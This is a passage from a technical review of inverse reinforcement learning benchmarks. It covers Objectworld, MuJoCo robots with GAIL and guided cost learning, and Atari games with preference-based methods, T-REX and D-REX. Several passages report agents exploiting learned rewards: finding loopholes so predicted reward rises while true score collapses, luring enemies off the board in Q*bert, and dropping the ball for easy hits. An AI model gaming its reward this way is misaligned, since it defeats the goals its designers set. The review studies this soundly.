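| Levine and colleagues | 32 × 32 | Not stated | Within 3 of colour 1 and 2 of colour 2 | Maximum-entropy policy |
| Wulfmeier and colleagues | 32 × 32 | Not stated | Same | Optimal policy with 30% random actions |
| Jin and colleagues | N × N | Not stated | Within 1 of red and 3 of blue | Not stated |
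| Ju | 10 × 10 | 25 | Within 3 of red and 2 of blue | Optimal policy |
| Rusu and colleagues | 32 × 32 | 8 to 50 | Within 3 of colour 1 and 2 of colour 2 | Policy for the true reward |

The features differ too. Wulfmeier and colleagues gave each object a single colour, so a cell has C distances instead of 2C.

These changes make the rewarded areas smaller and harder to find. An object of colour 2 has at most 13 cells within a distance of 2, and each of them can have a positive reward if colour 1 is near enough. In Jin and colleagues' version, the corresponding object has at most 5 cells within a distance of 1.

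The number of objects matters even more. If 25 objects of two colours lie at random on a 10 by 10 grid, about 70% of the cells have a positive reward, and an agent can hardly avoid finding one. On a 32 by 32 grid, the share is about 12% with 50 objects of two colours and under 1%, or about five cells, with 8 objects. Many grids with 8 objects have no positive cells. In those grids, the best policy is to avoid colour 1, which a linear reward can express perfectly.

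Ju's scores are on a different scale, with 48.9 for MaxEnt, 31.1 for its neural-network version, and 33.7 and 11.3 for Ju's own linear and neural methods. The rewards are between −1 and +1 and the discount factor is 0.9, so the value of any policy lies between −10 and +10, and the EVD, as Ju defines it, cannot exceed 20. The published numbers must come from a different calculation, perhaps a sum over several starting cells. Ju also describes an EVD of about 10.2 as very small, although by Ju's formula a policy that earned nothing would have an EVD of at most 10.

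The data requirements are just as hard to compare. Ju regards fewer than 200 demonstrations as very few on a grid of 100 cells, while GPIRL needed 16 on a grid ten times larger. The two figures do not show which method needs fewer demonstrations, because the grids, the length of the demonstrations and the way the score is calculated all differ. Methods can be compared meaningfully only if one team ran them all on the same grids.

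Rusu and colleagues did this with five types of reward, using 16 repeats and four transfer grids. Their hyperbolic rewards had the lowest EVD as the number of demonstrations and objects grew. Their comparison includes MaxEnt and DeepIRL but leaves out GPIRL, which had matched the true reward in 2011.

### What a low EVD in Objectworld depends on

Wulfmeier and colleagues point out that the features in simple problems like Objectworld are optimal, because the true reward is computed directly from them. The learner still has to find the two relevant distances among the distractors and combine them correctly, but it doesn't have to work out that distance to a coloured object matters.

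Wulfmeier and colleagues also tried a version without distance features, where the network's input was only which objects were in which cells. It needed more demonstrations, but its EVD converged towards that of the network with distance features. This result also shows that the EVD is forgiving, because the network could not represent the Objectworld rule exactly. The first two of its five layers covered blocks of 3 by 3 cells, so its reward for a cell depended only on objects up to two cells away in each direction. The rule also counts an object of colour 1 that is three cells away in a straight line.

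The main methods here are given the exact dynamics and plan exactly, as in Abbeel and Ng's gridworld. The results therefore do not show how the same methods would perform if they had to learn the dynamics or plan approximately.

The 2011 demonstrations come from the same model that GPIRL and MaxEnt assume. According to Kang's proof, the behaviour of such an expert identifies the reward up to a potential for each state. In Objectworld, the reward depends only on the cell, so two possible rewards can differ by a potential only if staying and moving change the potential by the same amount. This forces neighbouring cells to have equal potentials. With unlimited data, the demonstrations would therefore identify the reward up to a constant.

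Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints*, also rely on the expert matching their model, which assumes Boltzmann-rational behavior. If the observed actions come from such an expert, their algorithm recovers a reward by solving a set of linear equations for each state, without repeated planning. On Objectworld, it was up to several orders of magnitude faster than MaxEnt and DeepIRL. They claim to recover the true reward, but their equations still hold if the same number is added to the reward of every action in a state. This is the ambiguity Kang describes, and it reappears because their reward can depend on the action as well as the cell.

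Even with all these advantages, a wrong reward can have an EVD of 0, as in the five-cell corridor. Suppose a corridor has ten cells, no random moves and a discount factor of 0.9. An object of outer colour 1 is in cell 7 and an object of outer colour 2 is in cell 9. By the Objectworld rule, cells 1 to 3 have a reward of 0, cells 4 to 6 have −1, and cells 7 to 10 have +1. An agent that starts in cell 1 should walk through cells 4 to 6 and stay in cells 7 to 10, which gives a value of −(0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵) + 0.9⁶/0.1 ≈ 3.34.

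Now suppose the learner returns the closest linear reward from the proof above, 0.5 near colour 2 and −0.5 everywhere else. The agent again walks to cells 7 to 10 and stays there, so the EVD is 0. The learned reward has no penalty for colour 1, and no scaling or shaping of the true reward would produce it.

A transfer test can expose the error. If a second object of colour 2 is added in cell 1, the true reward stays the same in every cell, because cells 1 to 3 are too far from colour 1. But the learned reward is now high in cells 1 to 3, so the agent never leaves them. It earns no true reward, and the EVD rises from 0 to 3.34. Some new grids would not reveal the error. With colour 2 in cell 3 and colour 1 in cell 10, no cell has a positive true reward, so an agent that stays near colour 2 loses nothing.

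The same question applies to Rusu and colleagues' method, which did well on transfer grids too. Their reward is highest at one point in feature space and falls with distance from it. Under any such reward, whether the space is flat or hyperbolic, a cell whose features are halfway between those of two other cells must have a reward at least as high as the lower of the two. The Objectworld rule violates this condition. A cell at distances 1 and 1 from colours 1 and 2 has a reward of +1, and a cell at distances 5 and 7 has 0, but a cell halfway between them, at distances 3 and 4, has −1. The reward with the best EVD in their comparison therefore cannot represent the true rule, however much data it is trained on.

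The score also depends on the choice of policy. Levine and colleagues used the best deterministic policy for each learned reward, because a noisy policy would unfairly penalise methods that do not assume a noisy expert. Rusu and colleagues report the EVD for both kinds of policy. With the noisy policy, the scale of the learned reward matters, because doubling every reward makes the agent's errors rarer. A reward that is correct up to scale has an EVD of 0 under the deterministic policy, but it can score worse or better than the true reward under the noisy one.

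Rusu and colleagues have a more direct way to check whether a learned reward combines two features or only adds them up. They vary both features between a low and a high value and compute the same four-term difference as in the proof above. They applied this check to rewards learned from the movements of museum visitors, for which the true difference is unknown. In Objectworld, the difference is known to be 2 for a reward between −1 and +1, so the same calculation would show whether a method had learned the interaction that the environment was built to test.

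## From 2016: MuJoCo locomotion with experts trained by reinforcement learning

Objectworld has a complicated reward but is easy to plan in. In 2016, IRL researchers moved to simulated robots, whose reward is a short formula but which are hard to move well. The robots are simulated in MuJoCo (short for "multi-joint dynamics with contact"), a physics simulator that computes how jointed bodies move under motor forces and collisions. OpenAI included several of them in Gym, its 2016 library of test environments, and wrote a reward function for each.

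### Five robots and their rewards

The reward at each step has up to four terms:

reward = alive bonus + forward speed − control cost − contact cost.

The alive bonus is a fixed reward for every step in which the robot has not fallen. Forward speed is the distance covered during the step divided by its duration. The control cost penalises large motor commands, and the contact cost, which only Ant and Humanoid have, penalises hard impacts. In the table, v is the forward speed and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared motor commands.

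| Task | Robot | Observations | Actions | Reward per step | Random policy's return | Trained expert's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | One leg, moving in a vertical plane | 11 | 3 | 1 + v − 0.001‖a‖² | 14 | 3,571 |
| Walker2d | Two legs, same plane | 17 | 6 | 1 + v − 0.001‖a‖² | 1 | 6,717 |
| HalfCheetah | Two-legged runner, same plane | 17 | 6 | v − 0.1‖a‖² | −282 | 4,463 |
| Ant | Four legs, three dimensions | 111 | 8 | 1 + v − 0.5‖a‖² − contact cost | −70 | 4,228 |
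| Humanoid | Legs and arms, three dimensions | 376 | 17 | 5 + 1.25v − 0.1‖a‖² − contact cost | 123 | 9,575 |

The sizes and returns come from *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016). The reward weights are the current defaults in Gym's successor, Gymnasium, whose reference pages include *Hopper* and *Humanoid*.

An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. Hopper's ends early if its torso drops below a height of 0.7 or tilts by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), and Humanoid's ends early if its torso height leaves the range from 1 to 2. HalfCheetah's episodes never end early, according to Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah*.

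Hopper's reward is close to a weighted sum of its forward speed and the squares of its three motor commands, all of which the learner can observe. Given those features, even a method that cannot represent the Objectworld rule could easily represent this reward. A good score on Hopper is therefore weak evidence that a method can learn complicated rewards.

The alive bonus also makes some returns overstate how well the agent moves. A Humanoid that balanced on the spot for 1,000 steps would earn about 5,000, a normalised score of 0.52. A Hopper that did the same would score 0.28.

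Returns from different versions of these tasks are not always comparable. According to Gymnasium's documentation, training results from before and after a change to the Humanoid model in Gym 0.21 cannot be compared, and a bug in version 4 of the Humanoid environment sets the contact cost to zero. Observations in version 5 have 348 values instead of 376 because its developers removed 28 that were always zero.

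Nobody can compute the EVD exactly on these robots, because exact solvers work through every state. Splitting each of Hopper's 11 observation variables into ten intervals would produce 10¹¹ cells, about six million times as many as Abbeel and Ng's largest grid. Researchers instead train a policy with RL, which may not find the best one, and estimate its return from rollouts (runs of the policy in the simulator).

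### Guided cost learning

Learning a reward had the same problem as scoring one, because maximum-entropy methods such as DeepIRL use an exact planner at every training step to find the policy for the current reward. Exact planning requires known dynamics and a small number of states.

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, replaced the planner with samples. They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and assume that the expert produces a trajectory τ with probability

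p(τ) = exp(−c(τ)) / Z,

where c(τ) is the trajectory's total cost and Z is the sum of exp(−c) over all possible trajectories. To learn the cost, an algorithm makes the demonstrations as probable as it can, so it has to know how Z changes with the cost. On a robot, Z is an integral over an enormous space of possible movements.

Importance sampling estimates Z by drawing trajectories from some other distribution q and averaging exp(−c)/q. Suppose only three trajectories exist and their values of exp(−c) are 6, 3 and 1, so Z = 10. If q picks each with probability 1/3, a single sample gives an estimate of 18, 9 or 3. These average to 10, but any one estimate can be far off. If q picks them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, every sample gives exactly 10. The best q is therefore proportional to exp(−c), and finding it is an RL problem.

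Guided cost learning solves both problems together. It starts with a random controller, or with one fitted to the demonstrations, and repeats three steps:

1. The controller runs a few times in the simulator or on the robot, and the algorithm stores the trajectories.
2. The algorithm adjusts the cost, lowering it along the demonstrations and raising it along the sampled trajectories, with more weight on those that the current cost favours.
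3. An RL method improves the controller slightly for the new cost.

Earlier methods solved the whole control problem for each candidate reward, while this method takes a single small step towards a solution each time. It does not require known dynamics, and it returns both a cost and a controller.

Finn and colleagues tested guided cost learning on three MuJoCo tasks: steering a point around obstacles, reaching with a three-link arm, and inserting a peg into a hole with a seven-jointed arm. For each task, they wrote a true cost, trained a policy on it with RL, and recorded 20 to 32 demonstrations from that policy. Unlike the gridworld experts, a policy trained with RL is not guaranteed to be optimal for its reward. Guided cost learning generally handled harder tasks than two earlier sampling methods, which draw all their samples from a fixed distribution.

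They also tested whether the learned cost was useful by itself. On a real robot, with people providing the demonstrations by moving its arm, they discarded the controller that the algorithm had trained alongside the cost and trained a new one from scratch on the finished cost. In a dish-rack task, both controllers succeeded every time. In a task of pouring almonds into a cup, the original controller succeeded 84.7% of the time on new cup positions, and the retrained one 34%.

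The learned policy was good, but the reward learned with it was much poorer. Finn and colleagues explain that on complex tasks the learned costs describe the demonstrations only locally, and they note that a user can keep the policy and discard the cost.

### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon took that idea further. They pointed out that researchers often judge IRL algorithms by the behaviour their rewards produce, and asked why anyone should then go to the trouble of learning a reward. Their method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains the policy directly.

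It relies on the occupancy measure of a policy, ρ(s, a), which is the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. In the five-cell corridor, the expert's occupancy measure is the same five numbers as its feature expectations for pressing right, and 0 in every cell for pressing left. The return of a policy is the sum of ρ(s, a) times the reward, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return under every reward. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covered only rewards linear in the chosen features.

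Ho and Ermon prove that running IRL with no restriction on the reward, and then RL on the recovered reward, produces a policy with exactly the expert's occupancy measure. In this view, IRL is one way to match this measure, and the reward is the set of Lagrange multipliers that enforce the match. An algorithm that matches the measure in some other way does not need to recover a reward.

With only a few demonstrations, an exact match would forbid the policy from doing anything that the demonstrations happen not to contain. GAIL therefore uses a softer measure of difference, which it gets from a classifier. The method borrows from generative adversarial networks (GANs), where one neural network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. In GAIL, the policy takes the place of the image generator. Each round has three steps:

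1. The policy runs in the simulator and produces state-action pairs.
2. The classifier D trains to output a number near 1 for the policy's pairs and near 0 for the expert's.
3. The policy takes one RL step with −log D(s, a) as its reward, so it earns more for pairs that the classifier attributes to the expert.

The RL step uses trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far the policy can change in one update. Blondé and Kalousis (2019), in *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets*, call the classifier's output a surrogate reward that measures how similar the learner is to the expert.

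### Results on nine tasks

Ho and Ermon's protocol became a model for later work. They first trained an expert for each task by running TRPO on the environment's true cost. They then recorded trajectories from the expert, cut each one to about 50 state-action pairs, and trained every method on increasingly large sets of them. They reported the normalised score of each learned policy.

The nine tasks were the five in the table above, three classic control problems (balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link pendulum called Acrobot, and mountain car), and Reacher, where a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target. GAIL was compared with behavioural cloning, a feature-matching method based on Abbeel and Ng's, and a related game-theoretic method. The scores below are calculated from the published average returns. Each cell gives the score with the smallest set of trajectories, then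 with the largest.

| Task | Trajectories | Behavioural cloning | Feature matching | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1 / 10 | 0.29 / 0.87 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Acrobot | 1 / 10 | 0.56 / 0.84 | 0.54 / 0.98 | 0.98 / 0.97 |
| Mountain car | 1 / 10 | 0.62 / 0.76 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.97 / 0.98 |
| Reacher | 4 / 18 | 0.82 / 0.98 | Not reported | −0.61 / 0.89 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 / 25 | −0.04 / 0.84 | 0.21 / 0.17 | 1.01 / 1.08 |
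| Hopper | 4 / 25 | 0.01 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.93 | 1.01 / 1.00 |
| Walker2d | 4 / 25 | 0.00 / 0.24 | 0.54 / 0.65 | 0.73 / 1.02 |
| Ant | 4 / 25 | 0.39 / 0.77 | −0.46 / −1.18 | 0.76 / 0.98 |
| Humanoid | 80 / 240 | 0.13 / 0.59 | 0.53 / 0.54 | 1.07 / 1.08 |

GAIL's clearest advantage was on Humanoid, where it matched the expert with the smallest set of demonstrations. Behavioural cloning reached only 0.59 with three times as many. The usual explanation is that behavioural cloning's errors compound. A small mistake puts the robot in a position that the demonstrations do not cover, where the next mistake is likely to be larger.

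The two feature-matching methods earned between 5,093 and 5,412 on Humanoid, close to the roughly 5,000 a robot earns by standing still. In most of these settings, returns varied by only about 20 points between runs, which is more consistent with robots that stayed upright and barely moved than with robots that ran and then fell.

On Reacher, behavioural cloning did better than GAIL with four trajectories and about equally well with 11. Rewarding randomness in the policy raised GAIL's score with four trajectories from −0.61 to 0.28, still well below cloning's 0.82. Reacher's episodes last only 50 steps, so errors have little time to build up, and 50 state-action pairs cover a whole episode.

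On the easier tasks, the methods scored closer together than Ho and Ermon's summary suggests. They write that GAIL always outperformed the other methods on the three classic tasks, but feature matching scored slightly higher on mountain car with three of the four dataset sizes. On Hopper, feature matching equalled the expert with only four trajectories.

Some of the results are also noisy. Behavioural cloning's return on Walker2d fell from 5,947 with 11 trajectories to 1,264 with 18 and 1,599 with 25. More data should not hurt this much, so the drop is probably due to chance in training. For the four smallest tasks, Ho and Ermon averaged over seven policies trained from different random starting points, but they report no such repeats for the larger robots.

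The methods also used very different amounts of data. Behavioural cloning was trained on 70% of the demonstrations, with the rest held out to decide when to stop training, so with four trajectories it learned from about 140 state-action pairs. GAIL used all 200 or so, plus 25 million simulator steps on Hopper and 75 million on Humanoid. Ho and Ermon acknowledge that GAIL needs about as much interaction as TRPO needed to train the expert on the true reward. Blondé and Kalousis later reduced the interaction needed by up to several orders of magnitude, mainly by reusing past experience.

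Other researchers soon adopted the protocol. *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Baram, Anschel and Mannor, 2016) trained its method on 4, 11, 18 and 25 trajectories from a TRPO expert on Hopper and Walker2d, and copied the scores for GAIL and behavioural cloning from Ho and Ermon. However, the paper describes its trajectories as 1,000 steps long, while those in the original had about 50 state-action pairs each. If that is accurate, its method learned from about 20 times as much expert data as the methods it beat. On Hopper with four trajectories, it beat GAIL by only 55 points, or 1.5% of the expert's return.

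### Why a perfect score can come with an empty reward

For any given policy, the best possible classifier has a simple formula, which Baram and colleagues derive with Bayes' rule:

D(s, a) = ρ_learner(s, a) / (ρ_learner(s, a) + ρ_expert(s, a)).

If the learner matches the expert, the two terms are equal and D is 1/2 for every pair that either of them visits, so the reward, −log D, is log 2 ≈ 0.69 for all of them.

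A small table can show the whole process in the corridor. Suppose the learner starts by pressing the two buttons at random and ends by always pressing right, like the expert.

| State-action pair | Reward while the learner is random | Reward after it matches the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Right in cell 1 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Right in cell 2 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Right in cell 3 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Right in cell 4 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
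| Right in cell 5 | 2.70 | 0.69 |
| Left in any cell | 0 | No data |

Early in training, the reward is highest on the marked cell and zero for every move to the left, and a learner that optimises it finds the right policy. After that, the reward no longer distinguishes the marked cell from the others. The classifier has no data on pressing left, so it could output anything there. If it outputs 1/2 there too, the reward is the same everywhere, and a new agent trained on it could press buttons at random and get a normalised score of 0, compared with 1 for GAIL's own policy.

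Real classifiers do not end up exactly constant, because training stops before the match is perfect and the networks are only approximate. But the last classifier reflects the remaining differences between the learner and the expert, which may have little to do with the expert's goal. The last weights of Abbeel and Ng's projection method have the same weakness. If falling ends the episode, a robot can learn something even from a constant reward, as a learner could in a corridor where pressing left ended the episode.

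The problem comes from the form of GAIL's classifier, and a different form avoids it. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, use the fact that the learner's own probability q(τ) of producing a trajectory is known. Their classifier estimates the probability that a trajectory came from the expert as

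D(τ) = (exp(−c(τ))/Z) / (exp(−c(τ))/Z + q(τ)),

and only the cost c and the constant Z are learned. Take the three trajectories from before, with an expert that chooses them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. When the learner matches these, D is again 1/2 for all three. But D can only be 1/2 if exp(−c)/Z equals q, so the learned costs still imply probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The second trajectory costs log 2 ≈ 0.69 more than the first, and the third costs log 6 ≈ 1.79 more, exactly as in the true cost.

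"A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models" (2016) uses a classifier computed from a learned cost and the policy's probability density. It proves that training this classifier against a policy is equivalent to guided cost learning. According to the paper, the cost in GAIL stays implicit in the classifier and "cannot be recovered", so the user keeps the policy and discards the classifier. Adversarial IRL (AIRL, 2018) builds on the paper's classifier to recover a reward.

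None of this contradicts Ho and Ermon's claims, which are about imitation. *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) points out that they deliberately bypassed the IRL step and did not analyse the learned reward. The protocol is a problem when researchers use it to judge methods that do claim to recover a reward, because it scores the policy trained alongside the reward, and deleting the reward after training would not change the score. Behavioural cloning, which never has a reward, scored 0.98 on Reacher and 0.95 on Hopper. Retraining from scratch, as in the pouring task, at least makes the score depend on the finished reward.

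### Simulated robots compared with grids

Unlike the gridworlds, MuJoCo tested whether an algorithm could handle large, continuous state and action spaces without a model of the dynamics, which the main Objectworld methods were given exactly. Humanoid, for example, has 376-dimensional observations and 17-dimensional continuous actions. Gym also gave researchers a common set of robots and rewards, which the toy highways never had. A trained expert can generate any number of demonstrations with little computation, so researchers can vary the amount of data and measure how each method responds.

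In exchange, researchers could no longer plot the whole learned reward. Ju could show an Objectworld reward as a heat map, but a reward for Hopper takes 14 numbers as input and one for Humanoid takes 393. They also gave up the new random grids that Levine and colleagues had used for transfer tests. In the GAIL protocol, the learned policy runs on the same robot and the same ground as the expert. The starting position also barely changes, since Gymnasium's default for Hopper shifts each coordinate by at most 0.005.

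Unlike most of the experts on the grids, a TRPO expert is neither optimal nor noisy in the way that the maximum-entropy model assumes, so the proofs about what can be inferred from an expert's errors do not apply to it. GAIL's scores of up to 1.08 are consistent with a suboptimal expert, because if the expert were optimal, GAIL could score above 1 only through sampling error.

A TRPO expert is also unusually easy to imitate for a learner that trains with TRPO, because the same kind of algorithm found the expert's behaviour, an advantage that human demonstrations don't offer. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) tested more than 50 design choices by training over 500,000 agents on synthetic and human demonstrations. They concluded that synthetic demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones, and that algorithms tested only on synthetic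 experts may perform poorly on human data. GPIRL scored well with human drivers, but in a highway simulator, which is a far simpler control problem than a running robot.

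## From 2017: Atari games and ranked demonstrations

In an Atari game, the learner sees only the screen, whereas on a MuJoCo robot it sees at most a few hundred numbers and the reward depends mostly on forward speed. Researchers run Atari 2600 games through the Arcade Learning Environment, a software library that emulates the console and reads out the score.

### Why researchers chose Atari

The games differ widely. Pong and Breakout are about hitting a ball, Enduro is a car race, Beam Rider and Space Invaders are shooting games, and Montezuma's Revenge requires a long search through a maze. Each has a built-in score, which serves as the ground-truth reward. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) chose Atari for *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* partly because of this variety and the well-defined score, which let them grade agents objectively and simulate a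 person's judgement of which of two clips of play is better.

After standard preprocessing, an observation consists of four greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, describe two further difficulties. The score is discontinuous, since a shot that misses its target by a pixel earns no points. Experts also often have several equally good options. If an expert sometimes dodges left and sometimes right, a crude learner may reward both actions equally, and an agent trained on that reward may waver and crash.

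When Tucker and colleagues wrote their paper, RL agents trained on the game score beat humans on 70% of Atari games, but no IRL algorithm had reached human level on them.

### Adversarial IRL on Atari

Tucker and colleagues tried to close this gap with AIRL, the adversarial method whose classifier contains an explicit reward. They gave it convolutional networks, which suit images, and eight games recorded from a synthetic expert. This baseline never beat random play on Atari. One cause was that the classifier memorised the recordings, so it too often attributed new games by the same expert to the learner.

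They then trained the classifier on several past batches of the learner's play instead of only the latest, held the mean and spread of the reward fixed, and compressed each frame into a short code for the reward network. On Catcher, a simple game of catching falling blocks, the method came close to the expert, mostly because of the larger batches. On Enduro it scored some points, compared with none for the baseline and random play and over 400 for the expert. The agents learned to accelerate and stay on the road, but not to avoid other cars.

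### Preferences combined with demonstrations

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on Atari games using people's choices between pairs of short clips. According to Tucker and colleagues, these agents matched RL on the true score in most cases. Ibarz and colleagues later combined such choices with demonstrations on nine games. An expert game tester played three to nine episodes of each game, and a network learned to copy them. The agent then played, and an annotator picked the better of two 1.7-second clips. A reward network learned from these picks, and the agent trained on the reward network's output. The cycle repeated for up to 6,800 picks per game. In most runs, the annotator was a program that knew the true score. The agent never saw the score, or any signal that a life or a game had ended.

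With about 1,000 picks, the method beat pure imitation on seven of the nine games. Ibarz and colleagues also plotted the learned reward against the true reward over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. If the learned reward is right up to scale and a constant, the points lie on a straight line. In most games, the rewards learned from simulated picks came reasonably close to a straight line, especially over the longer stretches.

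A harder test froze the reward from the best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse than the one trained alongside the reward. Its predicted reward rose while its true score collapsed, because it had found loopholes. The frozen rewards looked accurate on the play used to train them, but new agents played differently. During normal training, an annotator could mark the use of a loophole as bad as soon as it appeared.

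Human annotators' preferences did not always match the game score. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so an agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. Choices between clips also don't show how much better one clip is than another. A clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 in the same way that it loses to one worth 100.

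### T-REX: one ranking, made in advance

In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation (T-REX), which replaces thousands of comparisons during training with a single ranking made beforehand. For each game, they trained an agent on the true score with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a simpler successor to TRPO. They saved its policy at intervals, recorded 12 full episodes from these checkpoints, and ranked the episodes by true score.

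Let R_i be the sum of the learned rewards over demonstration i. For every pair in which demonstration j ranks above i, T-REX adjusts the reward network to raise the probability

P(j preferred to i) = exp(R_j) / (exp(R_i) + exp(R_j)).

The loss is the sum of −log P over the pairs. If the two sums are equal, P is 1/2 and the pair adds log 2 ≈ 0.69 to the loss. If R_j is larger by 2, P is 0.88 and the pair adds 0.13. Learning the reward is ordinary classification, which needs no planner or simulator. PPO then trains a new agent on the learned reward, so the final score depends on that reward, unlike in the GAIL protocol.

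A ranking contains information that optimal demonstrations lack. The zero reward fits any set of unranked demonstrations, but with rankings it gives every pair a probability of 1/2, and almost any useful reward does better. In the five-cell corridor, the expert's runs fit both the true reward and "+1 for every press of the right button", but ranking two ten-step runs from cell 1 can separate them. In the first run, the agent presses right four times and then left six times, so it spends one step on the marked cell. In the second, it alternates between right and left and never gets past cell 2. Without discounting, the true reward gives the runs returns of 1 and 0, so P for the correct order is 0.73. The wrong reward gives 4 and 5, so P is 0.27.

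Brown and colleagues compared T-REX with GAIL and with behavioural cloning from observation, which infers the expert's actions from the frames. The table gives average game scores for the best of three training runs.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Cloning from observation | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 | 0.28 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 | 0.28 |
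| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 | 370 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in every game except Hero, and in four games it more than doubled the best demonstration's score. GAIL cannot use rankings, so it received ten episodes from the checkpoint that had produced the best demonstration.

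The plots of learned against true return included playthroughs that scored much higher than any demonstration. Learned and true return agreed well in Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders, but less well in Pong, Hero and Q*bert. Yet the most striking score was in Q*bert, where the agent scored 40 times as high as the best demonstration. It had found a repeatable trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations, luring an enemy off the edge of the board. An agent can therefore score very highly using a learned reward that predicts the score poorly.

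### Only the worst checkpoints

Brown and colleagues also ran T-REX on MuJoCo robots. They saved 100 checkpoints from a short PPO run and gave T-REX only the worst of them. The table gives the distance travelled. In the fifth column, the ranking is the order in which PPO produced the checkpoints.

| Robot | Checkpoints used | Best demonstration | T-REX | T-REX, ranked by time | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
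| HalfCheetah | Worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 7.4 |
| HalfCheetah | Worst 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 | 8.4 |
| HalfCheetah | Worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 | 26.3 |
| Hopper | Worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 8.1 |
| Hopper | Worst 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Hopper | Worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 12.6 |
| Ant | Worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Ant | Worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 5.8 |

With the nine worst Hopper checkpoints, T-REX went almost as far as PPO trained on the true reward, which reached 15.9. T-REX failed on Ant, where it reached 7.3, compared with 54.6 for the best demonstration and 182 for PPO on the true reward. The learned reward was also less closely related to the true one on Ant than on the other robots.

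For all three robots, Brown and colleagues added Gym's own control penalty to T-REX's learned reward, so the network did not have to learn that term. The penalty alone did not make the robots move forward.

### D-REX: rankings made with noise

T-REX still needs someone to rank the demonstrations. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) removed this step with D-REX, which clones the demonstrator and then makes the clone act at random a certain fraction of the time. On Atari, they used five fractions between 2% and 100% and recorded 20 games at each. D-REX ranks these 100 games on the assumption that more random actions, or noise, mean worse play, and then runs T-REX on them. In their tests on two MuJoCo robots and seven Atari games, performance fell almost steadily as noise increased.

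Rankings help because they narrow the set of possible rewards. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, w·φ(s), then ranking demonstration j above demonstration i requires w·(Φ_j − Φ_i) > 0, where Φ is a demonstration's feature total. This confines w to one side of a plane. If the planes were random, each new one would on average halve the set of possible weights, and seven would remove about 99% of it. The planes from real rankings are not random. Twelve ranked games yield 66 pairs, but when complete games are compared, the 11 comparisons between neighbours imply the other 55. If all the games come from one agent that steadily improves, the planes may also have similar orientations.

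D-REX beat its best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks. In Beam Rider it scored 7,220 to the demonstration's 2,216, and in Q*bert it scored 22,544 to the demonstration's 850 by exploiting a known loophole in the game. The exception was Pong, where D-REX scored −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14.

GAIL also did better in the new experiments. It had scored 0 on both Seaquest and Q*bert in the T-REX comparison, but with demonstrations of similar quality it now scored 554 and 738, close to the demonstrators' averages of 524 and 770. The zeros therefore reflect the particular setup of the T-REX comparison more than the limits of adversarial imitation on Atari.

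### A reward for lasting longer

Good players usually survive longer than bad ones, so a reward that tracks elapsed time can rank demonstrations correctly without any information about the task.

T-REX's training procedure makes this easier. In every game except Enduro, it compares snippets of 50 to 100 observations instead of whole games. It draws a snippet from the worse game, then one of equal length from the better game, starting at the same time or later. If the learned reward were the number of steps since the game began, the snippet from the better game would never have a lower sum. This reward would therefore agree with the ranking on every pair except ties, even if the ranking were random.

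The network cannot count steps from four frames, but in many games the screen shows how far play has progressed, for example by the number of bricks left in Breakout. Brown and colleagues found that this sampling rule worked better than random pairs, and say that it encourages rewards that rise with progress. Such a reward does no harm in Breakout and Space Invaders, where progress and score are nearly the same. In Pong, however, a long game can be an even one, and the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner.

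Brown and colleagues also collected rankings from online workers, and two of the results fit this explanation. In Beam Rider, the workers ordered only 63% of the pairs correctly, but the agent scored 3,457, slightly more than with a perfect ranking. In Enduro, where T-REX compared whole games without the sampling rule, the workers ordered 59% correctly and the score fell from 587 to 0.03. This is weak evidence, because it comes from only two games and Enduro's labels were also slightly worse. Running T-REX with shuffled rankings would measure the effect directly.

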